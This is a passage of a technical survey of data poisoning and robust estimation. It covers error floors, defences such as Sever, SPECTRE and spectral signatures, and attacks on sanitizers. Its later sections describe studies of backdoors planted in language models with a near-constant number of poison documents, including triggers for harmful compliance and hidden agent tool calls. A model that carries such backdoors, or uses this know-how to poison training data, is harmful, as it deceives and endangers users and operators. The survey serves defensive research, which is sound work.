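With d = 1,000 and ε = 1%, the defender needs about 6.4 million trusted points, and with that many would hardly need the rest of the data. Against an adversary that can replace points, the floor is twice as high, so 1.6 million trusted points are enough. If the clean data may be heavy-tailed, the floor is about sqrt(ε), and the defender needs only about d/ε, or 100,000, trusted points.

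The factor of d arises because the defender does not know which direction the adversary attacked. In one dimension, about 6,400 trusted points would bring the error below the additive floor at ε = 1%.

Detecting a hidden shift takes fewer trusted points than correcting it. Suppose a replacement adversary uses the perfectly hidden attack at ε = 1% in 1,000 dimensions, which moves the mean by 0.025. The defender has a very large poisoned dataset and compares its mean with that of m trusted points. Without poison, the squared distance would average d/m, with a standard deviation of sqrt(2d)/m. The attack adds 0.025² to it, which is three standard deviations when m is about 210,000. The defender could then detect the shift, but would need 1.6 million trusted points for their average to be more accurate than the poisoned estimate.

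### Adversaries that can only shift points

Some restrictions on the adversary remove the floor. One is mean-shift contamination, in which the adversary can move the centre of a bad point but cannot change the random noise around it. Kotekal and Gao found that the error in estimating a Gaussian mean then slowly vanishes as the sample grows. The error in estimating the variance shrinks a little faster, at a rate of order ε/log(1 + ε·sqrt(n)).

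Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination*, explain which kinds of noise make this possible. They use the characteristic function of the data, which at each frequency ω is the average of exp(2πiωx) over all the points x. Because every point is a centre plus independent noise, this function is the characteristic function of the centres multiplied by that of the noise. A statistician who knows the noise distribution can divide out the noise factor.

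The remaining function describes only the centres, a share 1 − ε of which are at the true mean. The adversary can change this function by at most 2ε at any frequency. Two candidate means that differ by r give waves whose phase difference grows with frequency. At a frequency of order ε/r, the waves differ by more than the adversary can hide.

Noise suppresses high frequencies, which makes them hard to measure. At this frequency, the characteristic function of Gaussian noise is only about exp(−c·(ε/r)²), for some constant c, so the statistician needs a very large sample to measure it. Other kinds of noise suppress high frequencies less. The following guarantees are for an error of r in one dimension, ignoring constants and logarithms.

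| Noise distribution | Sufficient sample size | With ε = 1% and r = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on an interval | 1/r | 1,000 |
| Laplace | ε²/r⁴ | 10^8 |
| Gaussian | exp((ε/r)²) | 10^43 |

Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form for the Gaussian. Their lower bounds for the other two are much smaller than the sizes in the table, so better algorithms may exist.

Some noise removes the high frequencies completely. For example, if the noise has density proportional to (sin(πx)/(πx))², its characteristic function is exactly zero beyond a certain frequency. The data then contains no information to distinguish means closer than a certain distance, so an error floor remains.

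*Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (2025) treats Gaussian noise with a known covariance in many dimensions. Diakonikolas and colleagues credit this line of work with the first polynomial-time estimator whose error is close to the best possible.

Whether a defender can assume mean-shift contamination depends on how the bad data got in. Wang, Chai and Gao (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, divide data collection into choosing the objects and measuring them. If errors can occur only in choosing the objects, the same instrument still measures every object and adds the same kind of noise. Their example is a sequencing experiment that includes a few cells of the wrong type by mistake but sequences every cell properly.

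An analyst who sees only the finished dataset and does not know how it was corrupted has to assume Huber's model. That model fits most poisoners who submit data directly, because they can choose the recorded values and so can use the least favourable poison, which the mean-shift model rules out.

A defender also has to choose between the two models. Wang and colleagues prove that a confidence interval valid against every Huber adversary cannot have the optimal length when the adversary can only shift points. Even under the mean-shift model, not knowing ε makes the interval longer. If the data is clean, the best interval has a length of order n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) when ε is known. If the variance is also unknown, the length cannot be shorter than order n^(−1/8). For a million points and ignoring constants, these lengths are 0.03, 0.001 and 0.18 standard deviations.

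### Adversaries that can only hide points

In realizable contamination, the adversary can only hide clean points, not add new ones. *Estimation beyond Missing (Completely) at Random* (Ma, Verchand and colleagues, 2024) introduced the model for missing data, such as a survey in which supporters of one party are less likely to respond. In the simplest version, the adversary looks at each point x and chooses the probability of hiding it, which can be at most ε.

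The density of the visible points, before rescaling, is then between 1 − ε and 1 times the clean density everywhere. The adversary can make two clean distributions indistinguishable only if the ratio of their densities stays between 1 − ε and 1/(1 − ε) everywhere. Two Gaussians with means δ apart fail this condition because the ratio grows without limit in the tails. An adversary that adds points faces no such upper limit and can fill in whichever density is lower, which is why Huber's model has an error floor.

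To tell the two means apart, the statistician has to look about log(1/(1 − ε))/δ standard deviations from the centre. At ε = 10%, this distance is 2.1 standard deviations for δ = 0.05, and about 2% of a Gaussian lies beyond it in one direction. For δ = 0.02 it is 5.3 standard deviations, and only about one point in 15 million lies beyond it in one direction. The error therefore falls very slowly here too.

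Verchand, Pensia and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional estimation with missing data*, give the best achievable error as

log(1/(1 − ε)) / sqrt( log(1 + ε²n/((1 − ε)·d)) ),

ignoring constants. In one dimension at ε = 10%, this is 0.035 with a million points and 0.022 with a trillion. The formula also covers values of ε above one half, where no estimator could survive an adversary that invents points.

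Reaching a small error r at a fixed ε takes about d·exp(1/r²) points, but efficient algorithms appear to need about d^(1/r²). With d = 1,000 and r = 0.5, and again ignoring constants, these are 55,000 and 10^12 points. The algorithm in *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* checks high-order moments instead of searching the tails in every direction, and the second figure arises because the number of these moments grows as a power of d. Verchand and colleagues find a similar gap for the covariance, but not for linear regression, where minimizing a simple convex function comes close to the best possible error.

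These results depend on the thin, exactly known tails of the Gaussian. Ma and colleagues show that if the clean data can come from any distribution with bounded variance, an adversary that hides points still causes an error of order ε that more data cannot remove. This is much lower than the floor of order sqrt(ε) under arbitrary contamination. At ε = 1%, for example, ε is 0.01 and sqrt(ε) is 0.1. The error is smaller because this adversary can hide at most a share ε of the points in any region, so it cannot delete a whole tail.

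In linear regression, what the adversary can corrupt can matter more than how much of the data it controls. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) considers output errors that are arbitrary but do not depend on the inputs. Because these errors cannot be correlated with the inputs, the estimated coefficients can converge to the true ones even if ε is close to 1. An adversary that can choose inputs and outputs together can correlate the errors with the inputs, which brings back the error floor.

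## Poisons that lower overall accuracy

Security researchers call a poisoning attack indiscriminate when it aims to make a model worse at its whole task, for example by making a spam filter misclassify more email of every kind. The theory of robust mean estimation applies to these attacks because training updates the model using an average over the data.

### From a mean to a model

Let f(w) be the average loss on clean data of a model with parameters w. Its gradient, ∇f(w), is the average of the per-example gradients, and each step of gradient descent moves w slightly in the opposite direction. When the data is poisoned, a share ε of the per-example gradients comes from poisoned examples. Estimating the clean average from this mix is a robust mean estimation problem with one dimension per model parameter.

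Suppose the estimated gradient is always within b of the true one. Training stops where the estimate is zero, so the true gradient there has a length of at most b. If f is convex and w* is the best choice of parameters, then

f(w) − f(w*) ≤ b·‖w − w*‖.

If f also curves upward at a rate of at least ξ in every direction, a property called strong convexity, then

f(w) − f(w*) ≤ b²/(2ξ) and ‖w − w*‖ ≤ b/ξ.

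With b = 0.1 and ξ = 1, the excess loss is at most 0.005 and the parameters are within 0.1 of the best ones. With ξ = 0.01, these limits rise to 0.5 and 10. The same gradient error can do far more harm when the loss is nearly flat in some direction, so a bound on the gradient alone is not enough to determine how much accuracy a model loses.

Estimating a mean is a training problem of this kind. If the loss on a point x is ½‖w − x‖², the best w is the mean μ, and the excess loss of any other w is ½‖w − μ‖². So every error floor for the mean is also a floor for some training problem.

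### Sever

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, turned this reduction into a general defence. The direct approach is to run a robust mean estimator on the gradients at every step of training. This works in theory, but a pass of the filter costs more than a step of gradient descent, and few passes remove any points. Their algorithm, Sever, therefore filters only after training has settled:

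1. Train the model on the remaining data in the usual way.
2. Compute each example's gradient at the resulting parameters.
3. Run one round of the filter on these gradients, removing high-scoring examples at random. If the filter finds no excess variance, return the model. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

As in mean estimation, each round either certifies that the average gradient is close to the average over clean examples, or removes examples, with more poisoned than clean ones removed on average.

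The theorem allows an adversary that sees the data and replaces a share ε of it. It assumes that at least (1 − ε)n of the n examples are good in the following sense, for every w that the model could take:

- the variance of their gradients is at most σ² in every direction;
- their average gradient is within σ·sqrt(ε) of the true one.

With probability at least 9/10, Sever then returns parameters from which no small permitted move lowers the true loss at a rate above γ + O(σ·sqrt(ε)), where γ is the tolerance of the ordinary training method. If the loss is convex and the permitted region has radius r, the excess loss is of order (σ·sqrt(ε) + γ)·r. If the loss is ξ-strongly convex, the excess is of order (ε·σ² + γ²)/ξ. None of these bounds grows with the dimension.

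The error depends on sqrt(ε) because of the bounded-covariance assumption, under which no estimator can achieve a better order. The mean-estimation example shows that the bound for strongly convex losses also has the best possible order in ε. To halve the gradient error, a defender would have to cut the contamination to a quarter of its level. Diakonikolas and colleagues say they would prefer a dependence closer to ε, but they note that the known ways to beat sqrt(ε) need either strong assumptions, such as Gaussian data, or a lot of computation.

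Even Gaussian data does not produce Gaussian gradients. In a linear regression with one input x drawn from N(0, 1) and independent noise e of variance 1, an example's gradient is t·x² − x·e when the current slope is off by t. This gradient has heavier tails than a Gaussian, and its variance is 1 + 2t², which is 1 at the correct slope and 201 when t = 10. Since σ² must bound the variance at every permitted w, a wide search region weakens the guarantee.

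For this reason, the paper's theorem on least-squares regression also requires bounded fourth moments of the inputs. It guarantees a parameter error of order sqrt(ε), but requires about d⁵/ε² examples, which is 10^14 for d = 100 and ε = 1%. For the hinge and logistic losses, which are common in classification, about d/ε examples are enough, but the bound on the excess loss is of order ε^(1/4). Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 0.32 at ε = 1%, which is too loose to predict accuracy well in practice.

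For a neural network, whose loss is not convex, the theorem guarantees only a point where the gradient of the true loss is close to zero. That point can be a poor local minimum.

In their experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues used a simpler version of Sever that removes a fixed share of the highest-scoring examples in each of a fixed number of rounds. The theorem does not cover this version, because it omits the random removal and the stopping test. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict protein activity from 410 features in a drug-discovery dataset, and the poison pushed it towards predicting zero for every input. With 10 poison points for every 100 clean ones, the mean squared error was 1.42 with Sever and between 1.51 and 2.33 with the other defences, compared with 1.23 on clean data. Most of the other defences did worse than removing nothing, because they deleted mostly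 good points, which gave the poison more weight.

### Certified limits on the damage

Most defenders in the 2010s used data sanitization, which is simpler than Sever. They removed suspicious-looking points and trained on the rest. Researchers usually tested these defences against a handful of known attacks, so it was unclear whether a cleverer attack would succeed.

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) shows how to bound the damage from every attack at once. It studies linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss, which is zero for a point well on the correct side of the boundary, is 1 on the boundary, and grows without limit as a point moves further onto the wrong side.

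Let F be the set of points that the sanitizer lets through, and let ε here be the number of poison points per clean point. For any classifier θ, define

U(θ) = (average loss of θ on the clean data) + ε·(largest loss of θ on any point in F).

The trained model's average loss on the clean data is at most U(θ). Training minimizes total loss over the clean and poison points, so the trained model's total is no higher than θ's, and θ's loss on each poison point is at most its largest loss in F. Since no point has a negative loss, the trained model's loss on the clean points is at most its total loss.

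For example, if some classifier has an average clean loss of 0.03 and a loss of at most 0.2 on every point in F, then 30 poison points per 100 clean ones can raise the trained model's average clean loss to at most 0.09. Every misclassified point has a loss of at least 1, so at most 9% of the clean points are misclassified. The defender looks for the classifier θ that gives the lowest bound, and the same calculation yields an attack that often comes close to that bound.

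The certificate is approximate because it assumes that test loss equals training loss and ignores any harm done when the sanitizer removes clean points. Computing it also requires clean data, so it can be used to compare defences in advance but not to provide a guarantee for a deployed model.

Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the sanitizer the true centre of each class. It discarded points that lay too far from their class centre, either in straight-line distance or along the line joining the two centres. They tested it on two image tasks, telling handwritten 1s from 7s and dogs from fish. With 30 poison points per 100 clean ones, the certified limits on the error rate were 7% and 10%, and no attack they tried raised the error rate above 4%.

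A real defender has to estimate the class centres from the poisoned data. With up to 5 poison points per 100 clean ones, the certificate still showed both tasks to be safe. But at 30 per 100, an attack raised the test error from 1% to 40% on the digits and from 1% to 22% on the dogs and fish. The poison shifted the estimated centres, which rotated the line between them, so the defence accepted points far outside the original permitted set.

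This gap between 4% and 40% arises because the defence computes each class centre as the ordinary sample mean of contaminated data. A robust estimator would limit how far the poison could move the centre, but the experiment did not test one.

Even the ideal sanitizer, which knows the true class centres, did not always protect the classifier. On IMDB, a collection of reviews that the classifier labels positive or negative, adding 3 poison points per 100 clean ones raised the test error from 12% to 23% despite the sanitizer. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the data's 89,527 word-count features, most of them irrelevant to the task, which give an attacker many ways to keep poison points near a class centre while still affecting the classifier.

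### Five sanitizers and a 3% budget

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five sanitizers. Each removed the 5% of points in each class that looked most anomalous by one of these measures:

- distance from the class centre;
- distance from the class centre along the line joining the two centres;
- loss under a model trained on all the data;
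- distance from the subspace that contains most of the data's variation;
- distance from the fifth-nearest neighbour.

The attacker could add at most 3 points per 100 clean ones, or 2.9% of the resulting dataset. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure, but the added points had to do damage whichever sanitizer the defender used.

On the Enron spam-detection dataset, the attacks raised a linear classifier's test error from 2.9% to 23.7%, and on IMDB they raised it from 11.9% to 29.2%. Older attacks, which ignored defences, failed against the same sanitizers. The newer attacks had much less effect on images. With the same amount of poisoned data, the error on dogs and fish rose from about 1% to 8%, and the error on the digits barely changed. Koh and colleagues suggest that the text datasets are more vulnerable because they have more dimensions and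 less clearly separated classes.

These sanitizers lack the property that makes a filter work. The distance check, the first of them, lets a cluster of poison at a typical distance shift the mean by ε·sqrt(d). If Enron's 5,116 features varied equally in all directions, the shift would be about 2.1 standard deviations, twelve times the sqrt(ε) floor for data with bounded variance.

The fourth sanitizer and a filter both look for the directions of greatest variance, but a filter flags points that lie far out along those directions, while the sanitizer discards points that lie outside them. A coordinated group of poison points can create a direction of high variance, which would help a filter find the group but helps the group pass this sanitizer. Poison points that lie close together also pass the nearest-neighbour test, and the poison has a low loss once the model has learned to fit it.

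Stronger regularization did not help either. Regularization penalizes large parameters, which limits how closely a model can fit any single point. In attacks on the sanitizer based on distance from the class centres, stronger regularization generally increased the test error, because the model became less able to fit the clean and poisoned points at the same time.

The attacks depended on some knowledge of the defender. When Koh and colleagues changed the loss function or the training method without adjusting the attack, the loss-based sanitizer removed much of the damage, but the other four sanitizers still failed.

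### The same kind of attack against Sever

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on Enron using the attack algorithm of Koh and colleagues. With 1 poison point per 100 clean ones, Sever's worst test error over all the attacks was 7.34%, while the worst errors of the other defences ranged from 13.43% to 20.48%.

With 3 poison points per 100, Sever's error stayed below about 7% on 42 of 48 attacks but reached 13.53% in the worst case. In the other six attacks, the first model classified some of the poison correctly. Those points had zero loss and zero gradient, so they looked harmless. After Sever removed other poison points, the retrained model misclassified these points, and their gradients became large. Sever ran for only two rounds in this test. When Diakonikolas and colleagues added a third, the error on all six attacks fell to 7.4% or less.

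That result is encouraging but weaker than it looks. Koh and colleagues added the third round after seeing which attacks succeeded, and a real defender would not know how many rounds to run. They also searched for the attack settings that hurt Sever most, but the attack itself was not designed for Sever. They suggested designing such an attack as a useful next step.

### How much of the damage the floor explains

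The two-distribution argument applies to classification. Suppose two clean distributions have the same inputs but give opposite labels to a share m of them. Their total variation distance is m, so an additive adversary can make them indistinguishable if m ≤ ε/(1 − ε). Every classifier mislabels each of these inputs under one of the distributions, so its error rate is at least m/2 under at least one of them, even though each distribution has a perfect classifier.

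With 3 poison points per 100 clean ones, ε/(1 − ε) is 0.03. A defender who assumes nothing about how labels depend on inputs therefore cannot rule out 1.5 percentage points of added error.

Koh and colleagues also point out an upper limit. If a defender could find the classifier with the fewest training errors, instead of the one with the lowest hinge loss, the poison could add at most ε/(1 − ε) to the error rate on the clean training data. This is because the best clean classifier can at worst misclassify every poisoned point in addition to its errors on the clean data, and the chosen classifier makes no more errors in total than the best clean one. For the same budget, the limit is 3 percentage points.

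The following table compares these two limits with the measured damage.

| Experiment | Poison per 100 clean points | Test error, clean | Test error, poisoned | Added error, in points | Range for the floor, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron, five sanitizers | 3 | 2.9% | 23.7% | 20.8 | 1.5 to 3 |
| IMDB, five sanitizers | 3 | 11.9% | 29.2% | 17.3 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Enron, Sever with a third round where needed | 3 | 3% | 7.4% | 4.4 | 1.5 to 3 |
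| Digits, sanitizer fitted on poisoned data | 30 | 1% | 40% | 39 | 15 to 30 |
| Dogs and fish, sanitizer fitted on poisoned data | 30 | 1% | 22% | 21 | 15 to 30 |

At the realistic budget of 3 poisoned points per 100, the floor accounts for at most about a seventh of the damage on Enron and a sixth on IMDB. Most of the rest on Enron is due to weak defences, since Sever kept the added error to 4.4 percentage points against attacks of the same kind. At 30 per 100, the floor is high enough to account for a large part of the damage, though not all of it on the digits data.

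These comparisons are rough because the upper limit holds for training data, while the experiments measured test error. Enron has more features than training examples, so a classifier can fit the training data well and still do worse on new email.

The hinge loss also contributes to the damage. A poison point far on the wrong side of the good classifier's boundary might have a loss of 21. Three such points add as much loss as 63 clean points that lie right on the boundary, so training may produce a classifier that fits the poison points but misclassifies many clean ones. Counting errors instead would give each point the same weight, but finding the classifier with the fewest errors is computationally hard in general. Part of the gap between the floor and the measured damage may therefore come from using a loss that can be minimized efficiently, and a better sanitizer could not remove that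 part.

The floor also depends on what the defender knows. When the defender knew the true class centres, the error on the digits never exceeded 4%, even at 30 poison points per 100, although the floor without any assumptions is at least 15 percentage points. A rival distribution with nearly a third of its labels reversed would have different class centres, so this defender can reject it.

### Stealthier poison in regression

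The experiments of 2017 and 2018 mostly concerned linear classifiers. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, studied models that predict a number, such as a loan's interest rate or a house's price. They used linear regression on four datasets and neural networks on two of them.

Their attacker balances increasing the model's error against keeping the poison close to what a clean model would predict. It knows the training data and the type of model, but not which defence the victim uses. They tested three levels of stealth against Sever and several defences designed for regression, including TRIM, which repeatedly retrains on the points that fit best, and Huber's method, which limits the influence of points with large errors.

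Most defences against the stealthiest poison left the model with a higher test error than using no defence. Even when the attacker ignored stealth, some defences helped only at low contamination, for instance below 15%. The defences did worse overall on the neural networks than on linear regression for the loan data.

However, a defence can do worse than no defence even when the attack does little harm, because deleting good data can easily add more error than removing the poison prevents. The undefended models' error fell as the attacker put more weight on stealth, which agrees with the theory that a closer match to clean data limits the shift.

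Most of these defences, including Sever, also need the defender to decide beforehand what share of the data to reject. If 20 of every 100 points are poison and the defence removes 20 clean points instead, the poison makes up 25% of the remaining data. The original form of Sever stops when the variance of the gradients is low enough, which should limit the loss of clean points, but the practical version keeps deleting points.

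Many of the failures also occurred at contamination levels of 20% or more, where guarantees for filters are weak or absent. For example, the proof for random removal allows the filter to lose a share 6ε of the clean points, so it guarantees nothing once ε reaches one sixth. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider contamination of 20% or more realistic when training data comes from many identical sensors, because an attacker can use one vulnerability to compromise many devices with little extra effort.

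At these levels, the poison can pull the model so far that clean points have larger errors than poisoned ones. In a synthetic example, TRIM began to miss poison at about 24% contamination, even though the defender gave it the exact number of points to remove.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose BayesClean, a defence that fits a regression with uncertainty estimates and rejects points outside an interval around each prediction. Poison that is inconsistent with the clean data widens the interval, so the defence deletes fewer good points when contamination is high. It does not require ε as an input. BayesClean improved on most of the other defences when contamination exceeded roughly 20% to 30%, including against stealthy attacks, but it has no guarantee that can be compared with an error floor. DUTI, which uses a small trusted dataset, also did well on most of the datasets, but not on house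 prices.

### Combining gradients from many contributors

In some systems, participants compute gradients on their own data and send only the gradients to a central server. This is called federated learning when the participants keep their data private. A hostile participant can send any vector instead of its true gradient. The server can defend against this with a robust aggregator, which replaces the plain average with a robust mean, such as the output of a filter.

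The floor then applies separately at each step of training. If the honest gradients along some line are Gaussian with standard deviation s, and 10% of the participants are hostile, no aggregator can guarantee an error below 0.140·s. The least favourable poison causes this much error with few extreme points. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues note that some attacks on federated learning already account for the risk of detection.

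A small error of this kind matters more when the attacker can repeat it. With 100 participants, the median along the line has a random error of about 0.125·s per step, almost as large as the attacker's bias. But random errors partly cancel over time, while a bias in a constant direction accumulates. Over 1,000 steps on a flat stretch of the loss, the random errors add up to about 4·s times the step size, and the bias adds up to 140·s times the step size.

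If the loss is strongly convex, this drift stops. As the model moves away from the best parameters, the true gradient grows until it balances the bias b, at a distance of at most b/ξ. Without strong convexity, a bound on each step does not limit where training ends up.

As with data grouped by source, the server can lower the floor by asking each participant to average over more examples, if all participants draw from the same distribution. If their data differ, as when different people type text, the honest gradients stay spread out no matter how many examples each participant uses, and an adversary can hide malicious gradients within that spread.

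An attacker who can submit only data has less freedom than a participant who sends gradients. The attacker must choose each poisoned example before training, and the example's gradient then changes as the model changes. On Enron, some poison points had zero gradient until Sever removed others. A bound that allows the worst possible gradients at every step therefore also covers data poisoning, but it may overstate the harm.

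## Poisons aimed at particular inputs

When an attacker controls a tiny share of the data, a defence that keeps the average gradient close to its clean value can keep the average harm across all inputs tiny. It does not guarantee that the harm is small on a few inputs the attacker targets, because a model's behaviour on rare inputs hardly affects any average.

Suppose a rare kind of input makes up a fraction q of all inputs. If poison raises the overall error rate by at most a, it can raise the error rate on the rare inputs by as much as a/q. When q is below a, a/q exceeds 100%, so the model may get every rare input wrong. A guarantee of at most one percentage point of added error therefore does not limit the error rate on a kind of input that makes up less than 1% of the total.

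A targeted attack tries to change the model's output on inputs the attacker chose in advance, such as email from one company. A backdoor attack makes the model respond to a trigger, such as a small mark in an image or an odd phrase in a text, which the attacker can later add to any input. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. Clean data may contain no triggered inputs, so q can be zero, and accuracy on clean data then puts no limit on the harm.

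### A small example

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on a million clean emails, half of them spam. One sender's address appears in 100 of these emails, all legitimate, and nothing else in the data helps classify mail from that address. An attacker adds 900 emails from the address and labels them as spam, which makes ε about 0.09%.

The share of spam in the dataset rises by less than 0.05 percentage points. But 90% of the emails from this address are now labeled spam, so a classifier that follows the majority label will block them all. Its error rate on all clean email rises by only 0.01 percentage points.

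A better learning algorithm would not solve the problem. If the attacker adds 100 emails instead of 900, the address appears equally often with each label. The dataset would look the same if the 100 clean emails had been spam and the attacker had added 100 labelled as legitimate. By the two-distribution argument, every classifier has at least a 50% chance of misclassifying mail from this address in one of the two cases. The floor on the overall error rate is only 0.005%, because the two clean distributions have a TV of 0.0001.

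Robust averaging of gradients doesn't help either. The 100 clean emails make up only 0.01% of the examples in the average gradient. An aggregator could lose their contribution entirely and still meet its guarantee, which allows an error of order ε or more.

### A near-constant number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter (a token is a word or part of a word). They also trained the two smallest sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. Each training set had 100, 250 or 500 poison documents scattered through it at random. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

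The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues considered an attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total. The table below gives their share of each training set and the corresponding error floors for a mean, in standard deviations, under additive contamination.

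| Parameters | Training tokens | Contamination fraction ε | Floor, exact Gaussian | sqrt(ε), for bounded covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 0.00004 | 0.006 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 0.00001 | 0.003 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 0.000004 | 0.002 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 0.000002 | 0.001 |

These floors are negligible. For the largest model, the Gaussian floor is about the same as the sampling error of a mean of 260 billion independent values. From the smallest model to the largest, the Gaussian floor falls by a factor of about 22 because the poison makes up a smaller share of the data. The backdoor still works about equally well, since its success depends on the number of poison documents.

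A likely reason is that the clean text never contains the trigger, so the poison documents are the only examples of what follows it, no matter how much clean text there is.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings. They resumed training a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The share of poison ranged from 0.1% to 5% across runs, but success rates were similar after the same number of poison examples. They also fine-tuned a finished chat model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

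However, further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The study also covered only simple behaviours and did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

Two papers from 2026 suggest that the number of poison examples needed depends heavily on the behaviour being implanted. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, testing a backdoor that involves hidden tool calls by an AI agent. No run with fewer than 750 poison examples installed the backdoor, even when they made up almost half of the data, and success became common only at about 1,000 or more. The number of poison examples again predicted success better than their share of the data did, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

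In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining set, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer's command line. The backdoor survived this clean post-training. After pretraining, the poisoned models' average benchmark scores were within one point of those of unpoisoned models. For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the attack worked at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of prompts with one kind of trigger and about 10% with another.

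With the less effective trigger and 2,500 poison documents, the rate was 1.4% in a single training run. That is ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed to produce gibberish, but about the same number of tokens. Their result therefore does not mean that 250 documents can plant every behaviour. Hu and colleagues also kept the training set the same size, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poison documents from the effect of their share.

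### Traces in learned features

A robust mean does not protect rare inputs, but the methods behind it can still help a defender find the poison. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) apply the idea behind filtering to the features that a neural network learns, which are the numbers that one of its later layers computes for each input. Their defence works as follows:

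1. Train a network on the poisoned data.
2. For each label, collect the features of all the training examples with that label.
3. Find the direction in which these features vary most.
4. Remove the examples that lie furthest out along it, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poison examples.
5. Train a new network on the rest.

The same method does not work on the raw images, because a trigger can be as small as a single pixel, which is tiny compared with the ordinary variation between pictures. But the trigger reliably predicts the attacker's label, so training tends to make the network amplify it. Working on one label at a time also raises the effective ε. In CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images with ten labels, 250 poison images are 0.5% of the training set but about 5% of the images with the target label.

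Tran and colleagues assume that the clean and poisoned features each have variance at most σ² in every direction. They prove that if the two means are at least σ·sqrt(6/ε) apart, some cutoff along the top direction separates all but a small fraction of the poison from all but a small fraction of the clean examples. At ε = 5%, that distance is about 11σ.

At that distance, the poison shifts the mean of the features by σ·sqrt(6ε), which is of the same order as the floor for bounded covariance. The guarantee therefore covers only poison that would noticeably move the mean. Weaker poison matters little for estimating a mean, but a defender against backdoors cannot ignore it, because it may still contain enough examples to install the backdoor.

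In experiments on CIFAR-10, the backdoors usually worked on 74% to 99.9% of triggered images before the defence. After the defence removed suspect images and the network was retrained, the success rate was usually within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. In two examples, the poison shifted the mean feature vector by only about 8% of the vector's length, but it raised the largest singular value, which measures the features' spread along the direction in which they vary most, by 35% and 85%.

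Tran and colleagues also tried robust optimization methods, a group that includes Sever, but these did not reliably detect the poison. This may be because a network with a working backdoor fits the poisoned examples well, so their gradients are small.

### Whitening with a robust covariance

The spectral method fails when the variance along the poison's direction, even with the poison included, is smaller than the clean variance along some other direction. Suppose the clean variance is 100 along one axis and 1 along another, and 2.4% of the examples are poison, placed 6 units out along the second axis. The poison raises the variance along that axis from 1 to about 1.8. The direction of greatest variance is still the first axis, along which clean and poisoned examples look alike.

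*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by whitening the features with an estimate of the clean covariance. In the example, whitening makes the clean variance 1 along both axes, so the poisoned axis stands out. The estimate has to be robust because whitening with the ordinary sample covariance would make the variance exactly 1 in every direction, including the poisoned one, and the top direction would no longer identify the poison.

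The method uses the covariance filter, which needs far more examples than dimensions. The networks had 4,096 features, so a covariance matrix would have about 8.4 million separate entries, but each label had only 5,000 clean images. Hayase and colleagues therefore keep only the directions of greatest variance, at most about 100, and run the filter on those directions. They then remove the examples with the highest quantum entropy scores, which combine several suspicious directions.

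In one test with 125 poison images, the backdoor worked on 63% of triggered images without a defence. The plain spectral method raised this to 83%, because it removed clean images instead of poison. SPECTRE reduced it to zero. Across 15 attacks of two types, including some that spread the poison over several triggers, the backdoor worked on at most 0.4% of triggered images after SPECTRE.

In the test with 125 poison images, the scores identified none of them without whitening, 51 after ordinary whitening and 124 after whitening with the robust estimate.

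Later tests were less favourable. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, tested both methods against eight attacks on CIFAR-10 but reported SPECTRE's results for only six. They measured accuracy on triggered images, which is low when the backdoor still works. In one attack, accuracy on these images was 20% without a defence, 31% after their version of the spectral method and 20% after SPECTRE, compared with about 86% on clean images. The spectral method largely removed the backdoor in about half of the attacks, and SPECTRE did so in at most one. The network and attacks differed from those in the original experiments, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

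*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), which studies small synthetic training sets made from larger ones, also found that SPECTRE worked on only some datasets. Both methods assume that poison and clean examples form separate groups in feature space. Khaddaj and colleagues note that an attacker who knows this can design poison that violates the assumption.

The method's guarantee would also be useless at the scale of language-model pretraining. At ε = 0.00016%, Tran and colleagues' condition requires the poison's features to lie about 1,900 standard deviations from the clean mean. Weaker poison might still be detectable, but the guarantee does not cover it. Pretraining text also has no labels to divide it into smaller groups with a higher share of poison.

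### The lethal dose conjecture

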